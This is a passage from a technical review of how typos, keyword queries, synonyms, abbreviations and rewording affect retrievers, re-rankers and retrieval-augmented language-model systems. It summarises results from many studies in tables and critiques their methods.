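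ToCoTR's 0.8-point lead over Sentence-T5 with Microsoft's checker isn't statistically significant, and it doesn't come from correction training alone. ToCoTR was also trained on wrong passages that a strong retriever had selected as hard to tell from the right ones. Without these it scored 29.8, slightly below Sentence-T5 with Microsoft's checker. Self-teaching contributed more than correction training, since removing self-teaching lowered the score to 27.3 and removing the correction stage lowered it to 28.7. Xie and colleagues didn't try running a spellchecker before ToCoTR, a combination that might do better than either method alone.

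## Keywords, abbreviations and reworded queries

A correctly spelled query can still differ from a benchmark question by being a string of keywords or by using different words from the page that answers it. Penha, Câmara and Hauff (2021) tested such differences separately in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators*. Removing the function words from web queries lowered a BERT ranker's score by about 1%, while replacing one word with a supposed synonym lowered it by 29%. Word choice therefore seems to matter much more than grammar, although some of the synonyms were bad.

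### Ten ways to change a query

Penha and colleagues started with UQV100, a collection of search queries written by online workers. The workers read about a situation, such as wondering what a Raspberry Pi computer costs, and wrote a query for it. They wrote an average of 57.7 different queries per situation. The researchers then labelled how pairs of queries differed. Rewording made up 33% of the differences, switching between keywords and natural language 18%, and changing the word order 6%. The other 43% changed what the query asked for. These figures don't include typos because the collection's creators had corrected the spelling.

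The researchers then used ten programs to change the queries. Three add a typo, two turn the query into keywords, one swaps two words, and two replace a word with a synonym. The other two paraphrase the whole query, one of them by translating it into German and back.

They applied the programs to 43 web queries and 200 questions. The web queries average 5.5 words and come from a 2019 competition that uses MS MARCO's passages. The questions average 10.5 words and come from ANTIQUE, a dataset of questions that need more than a short fact as an answer. BM25 found 100 passages for each query, and several re-rankers reordered them. The table shows how much nDCG@10 fell for BM25 alone and for re-rankers based on BERT and a newer language model, T5. Where two or three programs make the same kind of change, the table gives the average drop.

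| Change | BM25, web | BERT, web | T5, web | BM25, ANTIQUE | BERT, ANTIQUE | T5, ANTIQUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | 48% | 42% | 36% | 30% | 32% | 23% |
| Synonym | 27% | 29% | 21% | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| Paraphrase | 9% | 8% | 6% | 16% | 17% | 13% |
| Function words removed | 0% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 9% | 4% |
| Shortened to a title | 12% | 17% | 18% | 27% | 36% | 28% |
| Two words swapped | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 3% |

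The average loss across all query changes and rankers was about 20%. When BM25 searched with the original query and only the re-ranker received the changed one, the loss was 9%. So roughly half the loss occurs before re-ranking, because BM25 misses relevant passages.

The synonym figures are probably too high. Penha and colleagues checked the rewrites by hand and found that only 36% to 63% of the synonym versions were valid, depending on the program and dataset. One program turned "what is dark energy" into "what is blackness energy". They report replacing invalid rewrites with the original query before scoring, which should make the average losses in their score table smaller than the losses on valid rewrites alone. But the table's average loss for synonyms and paraphrases of web queries is about 0.10, while they give 0.08 for this category elsewhere, so some invalid rewrites may still affect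 the scores.

Changing a query can also help. Shortening "who is robert gray" to "robert gray" raised BERT's nDCG@10 by 0.34. Always using the best version of each query would raise a system's score by 0.08 on the web queries and 0.06 on ANTIQUE, but the system has no way to identify that version. Merging the results from all versions gave scores 3% and 10% below those from the original queries.

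### When function words help

The two ways of producing keywords had very different effects. The program that shortens a query to a title is a language model trained on pairs of long and short search topics. It can remove important words along with the grammar. It once cut "if i had a bad breath what should i do" to "if i had a", which the researchers marked as invalid. Much of the drop in performance from shortening is probably due to missing information rather than the lost grammar.

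*Deeper Text Understanding for IR with Contextual Neural Language Modeling* (Dai and Callan, 2019) separates the two more clearly. It uses Robust04, a collection of news articles with 249 search topics, each written both as a short title and as a longer description. One title is "air traffic controller", and its description asks about the working conditions and pay of air traffic controllers in the United States. Dai and Callan made a third version by removing function words and punctuation from the description. They compared BERT with Coor-Ascent, a ranker that learns from word matches and ignores sentence structure, using nDCG@20, which covers the first 20 results.

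| Version of the topic | Average words | Coor-Ascent | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 3 | 0.427 | 0.469 |
| Description without function words | 7 | 0.441 | 0.503 |
| Full description | 14 | 0.422 | 0.529 |

Adding the description's extra content words raised BERT's score by 0.034, and adding the function words and punctuation raised it by another 0.026. For Coor-Ascent, adding the function words lowered the score by 0.019.

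BERT can use function words because each layer updates every word's vector with a weighted sum of the vectors of the other words in the query and passage. Dai and Callan looked at these weights for the query "Where are wind power installations located?" and a sentence about wind power installations "in Germany". The word "in" received its strongest weight from "where". BM25 largely ignores common words like these. A sentence about the cost of wind power installations would match the same topic words but might not answer "where". The weights don't prove that this connection changed the ranking, so the lower score without function words is better evidence.

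BERT doesn't always do better with full-sentence queries. On ClueWeb09-B, a collection of 50 million web pages, a version of BERT that judges each page by its first passage scored 0.286 with keyword titles and 0.272 with full-sentence descriptions. Further training on a sample of Bing's search log raised these scores to 0.333 and 0.300, which widened the gap.

Padigela, Zamani and Croft (2019), in *Investigating the Successes and Failures of BERT for Passage Re-Ranking*, found that BERT's lead over BM25 shrank as MS MARCO's Bing queries got longer. On two-word queries, BERT's MRR@10 was 0.56 and BM25's was 0.27, a lead of 0.29. On ten-word queries, the lead was only 0.16. They had expected it to grow, since longer queries give more context. People use short and long queries to look for different things, so comparing short and long versions of the same topic would be a cleaner test. But a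 BERT model trained on search queries evidently copes well with short ones.

The loss was much larger when Ravichander and colleagues removed function words from SQuAD questions. BERT's score fell by almost 17 F1 points. A reading model probably needs the question word to pick the right type of answer, while a re-ranker can often find the right passage from the topic words alone.

### Retrievers built on large language models

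In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues tested the same five kinds of change on eight newer dense retrievers. The two oldest, Contriever and BGE-M3, are the same general type of model as BERT. Qwen3, Linq and GTE are general-purpose retrievers built on language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed are also built on language models, but their developers trained them for queries that require reasoning.

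The test queries came from MS MARCO, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and the financial dataset FiQA. Li and colleagues made the typos with Zhuang and Zuccon's program and produced keywords only by removing function words. They measured the loss as a share of the original nDCG@10:

drop = (original score − score after the change) / original score × 100%

The main results were:

| Change | Dataset | Retrievers | Drop |
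|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | MS MARCO | Contriever | 42% |
| Typo | MS MARCO | BGE-M3 | 17% |
| Typo | MS MARCO | Qwen3, Linq, GTE | 6–12% |
| Typo | MS MARCO | DIVER, ReasonEmbed | 27% |
| Typo | Natural Questions | Contriever | 24% |
| Typo | Natural Questions | Qwen3 | 10% |
| Synonym | MS MARCO | All eight | 22–27% |
| Paraphrase | MS MARCO | All eight | 13–20% |
| Paraphrase | HotpotQA | All eight | About 3% |
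| Function words removed | MS MARCO | All eight | 3–10% |
| Function words removed | Natural Questions | BGE-M3 | 20.5% |
| Function words removed | HotpotQA | BGE-M3 | 16% |
| Two words swapped | Natural Questions | Contriever | 3% |

The general-purpose language-model retrievers handle typos much better than Contriever. Li and colleagues suggest that pretraining on large amounts of messy web text may be the reason, but they didn't test this. DIVER and ReasonEmbed are also built on large language models, yet they lost more than BGE-M3, so using a large language model isn't enough by itself.

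For these general-purpose retrievers, keyword queries may now be a bigger problem than typos. If one query in ten contains a typo that lowers its score by 6% to 12%, the average loss over all queries is about 1%. Removing function words lowers scores by 3% to 10% on MS MARCO, and most web queries have few function words. The comparison is rough, because people who type keywords may choose them better than a program that deletes words from a finished query.

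Replacing words with synonyms hurt all eight retrievers about equally on MS MARCO, but part of this loss again comes from invalid rewrites. Li and colleagues used the same two synonym programs as Penha and colleagues, and don't report removing the invalid rewrites. Their example changes "when did the apple iphone se come out" to "when did the apple iphone se arriving out". If the earlier validity rates apply here, about half the synonym queries were invalid.

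Real differences in wording are still a problem. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) reports that a Qwen3 retriever's score on LIMIT, a test of dense retrievers, fell by 38.9% when synonyms replaced the words that queries and passages shared. The score of BM25, which matches words, fell by more than 89%, so adding a word-matching score wouldn't solve this problem.

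Li and colleagues think paraphrasing hurts short queries more because they have fewer other words to preserve the meaning. Queries average 6.0 words in MS MARCO, 9.2 in Natural Questions and 17.6 in HotpotQA, and the loss from paraphrasing is largest in MS MARCO and smallest in HotpotQA. But these datasets also differ in other ways, and Penha and colleagues found the opposite pattern: paraphrasing lowered BERT's performance by 8% on the short web queries and 17% on the longer ANTIQUE questions. A better test would paraphrase short and long versions of the same queries.

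Word order had an inconsistent effect. On Natural Questions, swapping two words hurt several of the language-model retrievers more than Contriever. Most of these models process text from left to right, so a swap changes the context for every word that follows. GTE also uses the words to the right, and its performance dropped about as little as that of the older models. But when Li and colleagues converted a small Qwen3 retriever to process text in both directions, it didn't become consistently more robust. They note that the conversion may need much more training than they gave it.

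### Model size and the spacing of vectors

Li and colleagues looked for properties that could explain why some retrievers lose less performance than others, and found that size helped within the Qwen3 family. On Natural Questions, a typo reduced performance by 17.4% in the model with 0.6 billion parameters and by 10.1% in the one with 8 billion. Larger models also generally lost less when synonyms replaced words or when function words were missing, but size helped less with swaps and paraphrases.

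Three models from one family are too few to establish a general rule, and training can matter more than size. ReasonEmbed is built on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but a typo lowered its performance on MS MARCO by about 27%, at least twice the drop for the general-purpose Qwen3 retriever of the same size.

The other promising property was how closely a retriever's passage vectors cluster. Li and colleagues sampled 100,000 pairs of passages and averaged their cosine similarity, which for two vectors *a* and *b* is

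cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where θ is the angle between them. The value is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A high average means that most passages lie in a narrow cone.

A retriever might be fragile if right and wrong passages point in similar directions. Suppose a query points in the same direction as the right passage, and a wrong passage is 10° away. If a typo turns the query 6° towards the wrong passage, the query is 6° from the right passage and 4° from the wrong one, so the wrong passage ranks first. If the wrong passage had been 60° away, the same typo would have left it 54° away and the ranking wouldn't have changed.

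The data fit this idea. On MS MARCO, the correlation between average similarity and the loss was 0.91 for typos, 0.92 for swapped words and 0.97 for synonyms. On Natural Questions, it was 0.92 for typos and 0.85 for synonyms. Paraphrasing showed no consistent correlation. But each correlation is based on only seven retrievers, because Li and colleagues left out Contriever, whose scores also depend on the length of its vectors. The same seven models appear in every dataset, so agreement between datasets is weaker confirmation than it seems.

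Li and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen3 retriever with a penalty for similar passage vectors. On FiQA, this cut the average similarity from 0.801 to 0.139 and left nDCG@10 on unchanged queries at 35.5. Yet the model did not become consistently more robust to any of the five changes, which counts against clustering as a simple cause of fragility. Spreading out the vectors may also make a changed word move the query further, which would cancel the benefit. Or some feature of training may cause both the clustering and the fragility. Clustering may still help developers spot fragile retrievers.

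### Abbreviations

Xu and colleagues suggested abbreviations and typos as reasons why Bing queries were less useful for training. There is much less evidence about abbreviations than about typos. None of the experiments below compares web queries that contain an abbreviation with the same queries written out in full.

In *CliniQ*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) split 1,000 patient records from hospitals into 100-word passages and searched them for diseases, procedures and drugs. They labelled each relevant passage by how it matched the query. For example, a passage containing "RA" is an abbreviation match for "rheumatoid arthritis". The table shows mean reciprocal rank, multiplied by 100, for searches within one patient's record.

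| Retriever | Same words | Synonym | Abbreviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 83.9 | 44.8 | 38.6 |
| BM25 with added medical terms | 83.9 | 53.1 | 38.4 |
| bge-base, 110 million parameters | 87.4 | 72.5 | 55.2 |
| NV-Embed-v2, 7 billion parameters | 87.7 | 84.3 | 71.5 |

Abbreviations were harder than synonyms for every system. Expanding queries with terms from UMLS, a large database of medical vocabulary, raised BM25's score on synonyms by more than 8 points but didn't help with abbreviations. Perhaps the database lacks many abbreviations doctors use in their notes, though Zhao, Chen and colleagues don't examine the cause.

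These searches have the abbreviation in the passage and the full name in the query, which is the reverse of someone typing an abbreviation into a search engine. The difference could matter a great deal because a 100-word passage usually gives enough context to tell that "RA" means rheumatoid arthritis, while in a two-word query it could also mean the right atrium of the heart. But web pages often contain the same abbreviation that people search for. A page about Ontario's student aid programme probably includes "OSAP", so BM25 could match it directly.

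Training can help a model match abbreviations in patient records. In *DR.EHR*, Zhao, Ying and colleagues (2025) trained bge-base in two stages, first on medical terms and then on search terms that a language model had generated from patient notes. The average of three ranking scores on abbreviation matches rose from 57.2 to 83.4. Training with only the second stage reached 78.3, so most of the gain didn't require special training on abbreviations. Pairing notes with the full names of their abbreviations in the first stage added about 2 points.

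Expanding abbreviations in medical literature searches has had mixed results. *A Medical Literature Search System for Identifying Effective Treatments in Precision Medicine* (2019) found that adding disease acronyms to queries retrieved more of the relevant articles without lowering precision. In *Document Retrieval for Precision Medicine Using a Deep Learning Ensemble Method*, adding gene acronyms had no obvious effect, because authors usually abbreviate gene names already. Adding other gene synonyms made the results much worse, since articles about treatments often didn't mention the genes. But gene synonyms improved recall for both BM25 and dense retrieval in *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026), where the queries were statements about particular genes. Whether expansion helps therefore depends on whether the relevant documents contain the added terms.

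A search system can also expand abbreviations in the documents. *ReSearch* (Sun, Wen and Yang, 2026) adds the full name after each abbreviation in descriptions of Earth science data, so that "MODIS" is followed by "Moderate Resolution Imaging Spectroradiometer". The system then doesn't have to infer what a short query means, but it still needs the right expansion for each abbreviation.

Company abbreviations are harder because outsiders may use the same letters for something else. *Golden-Retriever* (2024) describes a system that finds and defines company jargon in a question before searching. In a test where language models only had to list the abbreviations in a question, Llama 3 also guessed what they stood for, such as "Good Till Cancelled" for "GTC" and "Single-Page Application" for "SPA". If a company used those letters differently, adding these guesses to the query would send the search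 to the wrong documents.

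## Language models that search before answering

When a chat assistant searches the web, its language model can fix a typo or rephrase an odd question before searching, but the user's wording can still affect accuracy a lot. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026), one system's accuracy on questions that need facts from several articles fell from 59.2% to 43.4% when people reworded the questions. The same language model lost only about 5 points with a different search method.

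### From question to answer

These systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the language model receives passages from a search along with the question. The simplest kind searches once, using the question exactly as the user typed it. In adaptive RAG, the model decides whether to search, writes its own search queries and can search several times.

One of Jang and colleagues' questions asks for the child of the director of the 1996 film *Mukhyamantri*. An adaptive system first decides whether it can answer without searching. If it can't, it searches for the film's director and reads the results. It then searches for the director's children, reads again and answers. Different wording can affect any of these steps, and early errors carry over. For example, if the first search returns the wrong film, the second query will contain the wrong name.

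### Questions reworded by people

Jang and colleagues used questions from six datasets, including SQuAD and Natural Questions. Three of the datasets, among them 2WikiMultiHopQA, have questions that need facts from more than one article. Twelve volunteers, told to imagine asking a model like ChatGPT, wrote two new versions of each of 600 questions, 100 from each dataset. The researchers also used software to make six other versions of 500 questions from each dataset: informal, hard to read, phrased as a statement, phrased as a command, misspelled, and ungrammatical.

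The experiments used two methods of controlling the search. DRAGIN tracks the model's word probabilities as the model writes and starts a search when it seems uncertain. Search-o1 lets the model request searches as part of its reasoning. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer.

The table shows accuracy for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, with Search-o1.

| Dataset | Search method | Original | Reworded by people | Misspelled by software |
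|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | BM25 | 38.2 | 28.8 | 29.2 |
| TriviaQA | BM25 | 77.6 | 69.2 | 72.0 |
| HotpotQA | BM25 | 60.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| MuSiQue | BM25 | 33.8 | 27.0 | 24.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | BM25 | 62.2 | 57.5 | 49.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Contriever | 59.2 | 43.4 | 45.8 |

With BM25, human rewording lowered scores by 5 to 9 points. The table leaves out Natural Questions because its scores varied too much between runs, and the model scored higher on the misspelled questions than on the originals.

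The much larger loss with Contriever, a dense retriever, is surprising because dense retrievers can match different words with the same meaning. But Contriever is an old model, and Li and colleagues found that typos reduced its performance far more than that of newer retrievers. We therefore can't use the 15.8-point drop to predict how a system with a current retriever would do.

The exact losses are also uncertain. Only 100 questions per dataset have human rewrites, so a drop of 5 points could be due to chance, though one of 16 points very probably isn't. Jang and colleagues don't say whether the original scores with Contriever cover the same 100 questions or all 500. In another comparison in their paper, QwQ-32B scores 33.0% on the original SQuAD questions and 28.5% on the rewrites, a loss half as large as the one in the table.

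The misspelled questions contain many more errors than people usually make when typing. In the question about *Mukhyamantri*, the software changed "the child of" to "ght childer ar" and also misspelled "director" and "film". The software misspelled 5 of the 12 words, or about 42%, while Ravichander and colleagues' annotators made errors in about 9% of words.

The human rewrites have the opposite problem, because some change the question. The instructions allowed rewrites to lose, add or simplify information as long as the original answer still fitted. One original question asks which of two films, *The Adventures of Priscilla, Queen of the Desert* or *Harvest: 3,000 Years*, has the director who was born earlier. The rewrite begins "Who was born first director of", so it asks for a person. A model that answered the rewrite correctly with "Haile Gerima", the director of *Harvest*, would get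 no credit, because the reference answer is the film's title. Two of the authors checked a sample of the software's versions and passed at least 96% of the sample, but the paper reports no similar check of the human ones.

The volunteers also saw the answer before rewriting the question. They were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in language processing or related fields who often used AI tools. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the volunteers' questions may therefore differ from what the public types.

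Jang and colleagues also tested one closed model, GPT-4o mini. Its accuracy fell from 27.0% to 14.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA but only from 17.0% to 16.0% on SQuAD. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and the other two models, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 8B, are also old. Their drops in accuracy show that the problem exists, but not how large it is in the best systems of late 2026.

### The decision to search

In up to 55% of cases, depending on the dataset, rewording changed whether the 32-billion-parameter model decided to search. This figure counts a question if either of its two rewrites led to a different decision from the original. The share for a single rewrite is lower. If each rewrite changes the decision with probability *f*, independently of the other, then

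1 − (1 − f)<sup>2</sup> = 0.55

and *f* is about 0.33. The true value could be higher, because a question near the borderline would probably flip with both rewrites.

Randomness in how the model picks words is not the main cause of the flips. On SQuAD, the flip rate was 45.5% at the usual setting and still 44.6% when the model always picked the most probable next word.

Many of the flips probably do no harm. An unnecessary search takes time, but accuracy suffers mainly when the model skips a search it needed. Jang and colleagues call it overconfidence when the model doesn't search for a question it can't answer unaided. In their main results for the software's versions, the rate of overconfidence was at most 9.4%, and misspelled questions had some of the highest rates.

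Newer models differ widely in how often they search, even when given identical prompts. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Claude therefore searched for at least 685 prompts that GPT-5.3-chat answered without searching. The developer's instructions explain part of such differences. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched for 478 prompts, down from 634.

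A wrong decision about whether to search also harms some systems' answers more than others'. For the prompts on which GPT-5.3-chat chose to search, blocking the search lowered its average factuality rating from 3.50 to 2.81 out of 5. For Claude, blocking the search raised the rating slightly, from 3.29 to 3.41. A language model gave these ratings, and human ratings were within one point of them only 67% to 77% of the time, so the small difference for Claude is weak evidence that searching made its answers worse. Amani and colleagues didn't reword the prompts, so their results don't show how often rewording changes these newer models' decisions about whether to search.

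### Drifting search queries

Jang and colleagues propose a chain of causes for the lower accuracy on human rewrites. The rewrites are shorter than the other versions, and the model assigns their wording a lower probability. It therefore writes different search queries, which miss the passages with the evidence, and the final answer is wrong.

To measure the drift, they compared the search queries that the model wrote for the original question with those it wrote for the rewrite. If *q<sub>t</sub>* and *q′<sub>t</sub>* are the vectors of the two queries at step *t*, and there are *T* steps, the mean similarity is

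MSS = (1/T) × Σ<sub>t</sub> cos(q<sub>t</sub>, q′<sub>t</sub>)

They also measured the share of steps at which the search returned none of the passages with the evidence. For Search-o1, they report these rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1:

| Relationship | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Length of the rewrite and similarity of the search queries | 0.29 |
| Improbability of the wording and similarity of the search queries | −0.15 |
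| Similarity of the search queries and divergence of the passages | −0.75 |
| Similarity of the search queries and share of steps without evidence | −0.35 |
| Share of steps without evidence and the accuracy gap | −0.20 |

The strongest correlation is the least informative, since different search queries naturally return different passages. The ones that connect the wording to the answer are all weak. If length affected accuracy only through this chain, the correlation between the two would be roughly the product of the links:

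0.29 × 0.35 × 0.20 ≈ 0.02

The chain may describe some failures well, but it can't explain much of the difference between short and long rewrites.

The question about the two films is also Jang and colleagues' example of drift. The rewrite ends with the typo "Yearst", but the model corrected it, and its first two searches were almost identical to those for the original question. By the fourth search, the model was looking for a Korean film, although *Harvest* is Ethiopian, and it found no evidence. But with the original question, the model's fourth search was for the birth year of Giuliano Carnimeo, who directed neither film, though the researchers still counted the results as containing evidence. Both series of searches went wrong, in different ways, and the wording may have had little to do with it.

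An agent's search queries can differ between runs even when the question is the same. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) ran an agent five times on each question and measured how many words the runs' search queries shared, on a scale from 0 to 1. On BrowseComp, where the agent often failed to find a good search direction, the overlap fell from 0.53 in the first round to 0.16 in the third. On two other benchmarks, it was still above 0.54 in the third round.

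Much of the drift that Jang and colleagues report may be ordinary variation of this kind. On 2WikiMultiHopQA with BM25, misspelling a question changed the number of searches by 79% on average. Turning it into a command changed the number by 83%, yet accuracy on commands was 63.7%, slightly above the 62.2% on the originals. A better baseline would be the drift between two runs of each original question, since only drift beyond that level could come from the rewording.

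### Search errors and reading errors

Three studies from 2025 tested simpler systems that search with the question as typed, which makes it easier to see where performance drops. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues tested the search and the language model separately and then together. In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues focused on tone and grammar. In *QE-RAG*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested only typing and spelling errors, but also tried to recover the performance lost to them.

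Two of the studies measured recall@5, which is roughly how often the top five passages include what the system needs.

| | Perçin and colleagues | Cao and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Natural Questions, HotpotQA, biomedical questions | Natural Questions, MS MARCO, two sets about named people and things | Natural Questions and five other sets |
| Typos | In 10% or 25% of words, but not in common words | 20% chance for each word | 30% chance for each word, in 20% or 40% of queries |
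| Other changes | Formal, padded or vague wording | Informal, polite or hard-to-read wording, and translation into Afrikaans and back | None |
| Language models | Three, with 7–8 billion parameters | Nine, with 2–72 billion | Two, with 7–8 billion |
| Effect of typos | Recall@5 on Natural Questions fell from 64.6% to 50.0% or 34.4% with the best retriever | Recall@5 fell by 18.5% on average | F1 fell from 41.8 to 38.0 or 34.4 |

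Perçin and colleagues found that typos usually harmed the search more than the language model. When they gave the models the right passages directly, typos usually did little harm, especially when they affected 10% of words. The same typos did much more harm when the models had no passages. On Natural Questions, the accuracy of the whole system rose and fell with that of the search.

A poor search lowers the final accuracy by less than one might expect, because the model can answer some questions without the right passage. If the search finds the passage for a share *r* of questions, and the model answers correctly with probability *a* when it has the passage and *b* when it doesn't, then

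accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose that *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.3. If typos lower *r* from 0.65 to 0.50, roughly the drop in the table, accuracy falls from 0.625 to 0.55, which is half the drop in *r*. A system that searches still depends more on wording than one that doesn't. On PopQA, one of the sets about named people and things, Cao and colleagues' changes lowered the accuracy of systems with search by 22.5% on average, compared with 10.8% for the language models alone.

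Errors can also come from the language model. When Perçin and colleagues added background information to the biomedical questions, the answers got much worse even when the model had the right passages, so a better retriever wouldn't have solved the problem.

Some of the larger losses Cao and colleagues found are due more to their tests than to the systems. Informal wording lowered recall@5 on MS MARCO by 40% with Contriever, but by only 16% with ModernBERT Embed, a newer retriever. Their informal questions were also chatty, as in "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne?", and about 14 tokens longer than the originals, whereas people who type carelessly into a search box rarely add words.

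The measured loss also depends on how answers are marked. Cao and colleagues' main score is based on whether the model's reply contains the exact reference answer. By this score, informal wording lowered Qwen2.5-72B's performance on MS MARCO by 20.7%. When GPT-5-mini judged whether the answers were correct, the loss was 4.1%. The informal questions apparently changed how the model phrased its answers more than whether they were correct. For typos, the two marking methods gave similar losses on most of the datasets.

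Translating questions into Afrikaans and back lowered answer scores the most, by 22% to 34% depending on the dataset. Cao and colleagues conclude that RAG systems are more vulnerable to changes in sentence structure than to surface errors. But translation also damages names. It changed the ship "HMS Blankney" to "HMS Blankey", a typo in the most important word of the question. The loss was largest on PopQA, where questions depend heavily on names, so damaged names may explain much of the loss.

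In Zhang and colleagues' tests, spelling errors in 20% of queries lowered the average F1 score by 3.8 points, so each affected query lost about 3.8 / 0.2 = 19 points, or 45% of its score. Their results with errors in 40% of queries give almost the same figure. In Cao and colleagues' tests, typos lowered answer scores by about 13%. If one query in ten is misspelled, as Google reports, misspellings would lower the average score over all queries by about 1% to 5%. The upper figure is probably too high for ordinary typing, because Zhang and colleagues introduced errors into up to three times as many words as Ravichander and colleagues' annotators got wrong.

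### Rewriting the query and other repairs

To see which corrections helped, Zhang and colleagues gave language models either the misspelled or the correct question, along with passages found by searching with either version. Correcting the question helped even when the passages came from the misspelled search, and better passages helped even when the question stayed misspelled. Correcting the spelling for both the model and the search worked best.

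They then tried two repairs that require training. For the first, they trained the retriever on HotpotQA questions, 20% of which contained errors. For the second, they also trained the language model to correct a query using passages retrieved with the misspelled version. They compared these repairs with two methods that need no training. One asks the language model to correct the query. The other, HyDE, asks it to write an imaginary passage that answers the question, then searches for real passages similar to it.

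| Method | F1, no errors | F1, errors in 20% of queries | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 41.8 | 38.0 | 3.8 |
| Retriever trained on errors | 42.3 | 39.1 | 3.2 |
| The same, with trained query correction | 42.3 | 40.2 | 2.2 |
| Query correction without training | 27.9 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| HyDE | 12.8 | 12.2 | 0.7 |

The two trained repairs together reduced the loss by a little over 40%, mostly by correcting the query. About half of the trained retriever's gain also appeared on questions without errors, so that half came from better training in general rather than greater tolerance of typos.

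Asking an untrained model to correct the query hurt results more than the typos did. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, in which the model replaces unusual but correct wording with something more common. Both language models were small, and a stronger one would probably make fewer such mistakes.

HyDE did so badly even on clean questions that the way it was set up may be at fault. Cao and colleagues tried it on PopQA and found a much smaller effect. It improved answers to reworded questions by 3.8% and worsened answers to the original questions by 1.9%. For questions translated into Afrikaans and back, it lowered recall@5 by 11%, perhaps because the model wrote its hypothetical passage about the wrong name.

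Re-ranking worked better in the same tests. On reworded questions, it raised recall@5 by 16.6% and improved the answers by 8.5%. On the originals, the gains were 7.4% and 1.8%. Re-ranking can help because rewording often moves the right passage down the list without removing it. With Contriever, typos lowered recall@5 by 22% but recall@100 by only 12%. Even with re-ranking, results were worse on reworded questions than on the originals.

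### Longer prompts and queries written by models

Experiments so far have mostly started from benchmark questions or traditional search queries, but people write longer prompts to chat assistants. Amani and colleagues collected 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of the prompts they compared with search queries had more than 20 words. In *Data Discovery using LLMs* (2025), people using language models to find research data wrote prompts that averaged 22 words in one task and 34 in another, far more than the estimated nine words of a search in Google's AI Mode. Only three of the 264 prompts were plain keyword queries.

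Long prompts make retrieval harder for a system that searches with the user's exact words. When Perçin and colleagues padded Natural Questions queries with background information, BM25's recall@5 fell from 35.9% to 23.6%, and the best dense retriever's fell from 64.6% to 55.1%. BM25 probably did worse because it also matches passages against the padding.

Chat assistants avoid much of this problem by writing their own shorter queries. Almost all the queries that Amani and colleagues recorded had fewer than 10 to 15 words, though they were still longer than traditional search queries. The assistants also averaged more than one query per prompt, from 1.8 for Claude to 4.6 for Grok.

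Programs that search without a person choosing each query, often called agents, write queries of similar length. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million requests that agents sent to an academic search service in the second half of 2025. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) recorded what small open agents searched for when given questions from existing datasets.

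| Queries | Average words |
|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues, searches for facts | 7.6 |
| Ning and colleagues, searches for instructions | 10.6 |
| Ning and colleagues, searches that require reasoning | 12.7 |
| Pezzuti and colleagues, original MS MARCO queries | 6.4 |
| Pezzuti and colleagues, agents' queries for MS MARCO | 6.2–7.0 |
| Pezzuti and colleagues, original HotpotQA questions | 15.7 |
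| Pezzuti and colleagues, agents' queries for HotpotQA | 8.3–13.7 |

The agents kept short queries at roughly the same length and shortened long ones. The 13.7-word average comes from an agent that hardly ever searched. The other two agents' queries averaged between 8.3 and 9.4 words on HotpotQA, close in length to those in Natural Questions.

Ning and colleagues found that, on average, 54% of the terms an agent added to a later query had already appeared in the passages it had retrieved. Some of these matches must be coincidences, because the passages contain many words. But an agent that has read a page can use its words in the next search, much as SQuAD's workers could borrow from the paragraph in front of them. If agents do this, word matching should work better on their later queries than on the first one, which they write before reading anything. None of these studies tests this directly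 by comparing BM25 and dense retrievers on first and later queries.

Agents also differ in how they write their queries. *DeepStress* (2026) found that agents built on GPT-5-mini often put words in quotation marks to ask for an exact match. Another agent, SpiqaDR, almost never did, which fits its training with a dense retriever. Quotation marks help only if the search engine treats them as an instruction, so even a correctly spelled query that works well with one search engine may work badly with another.
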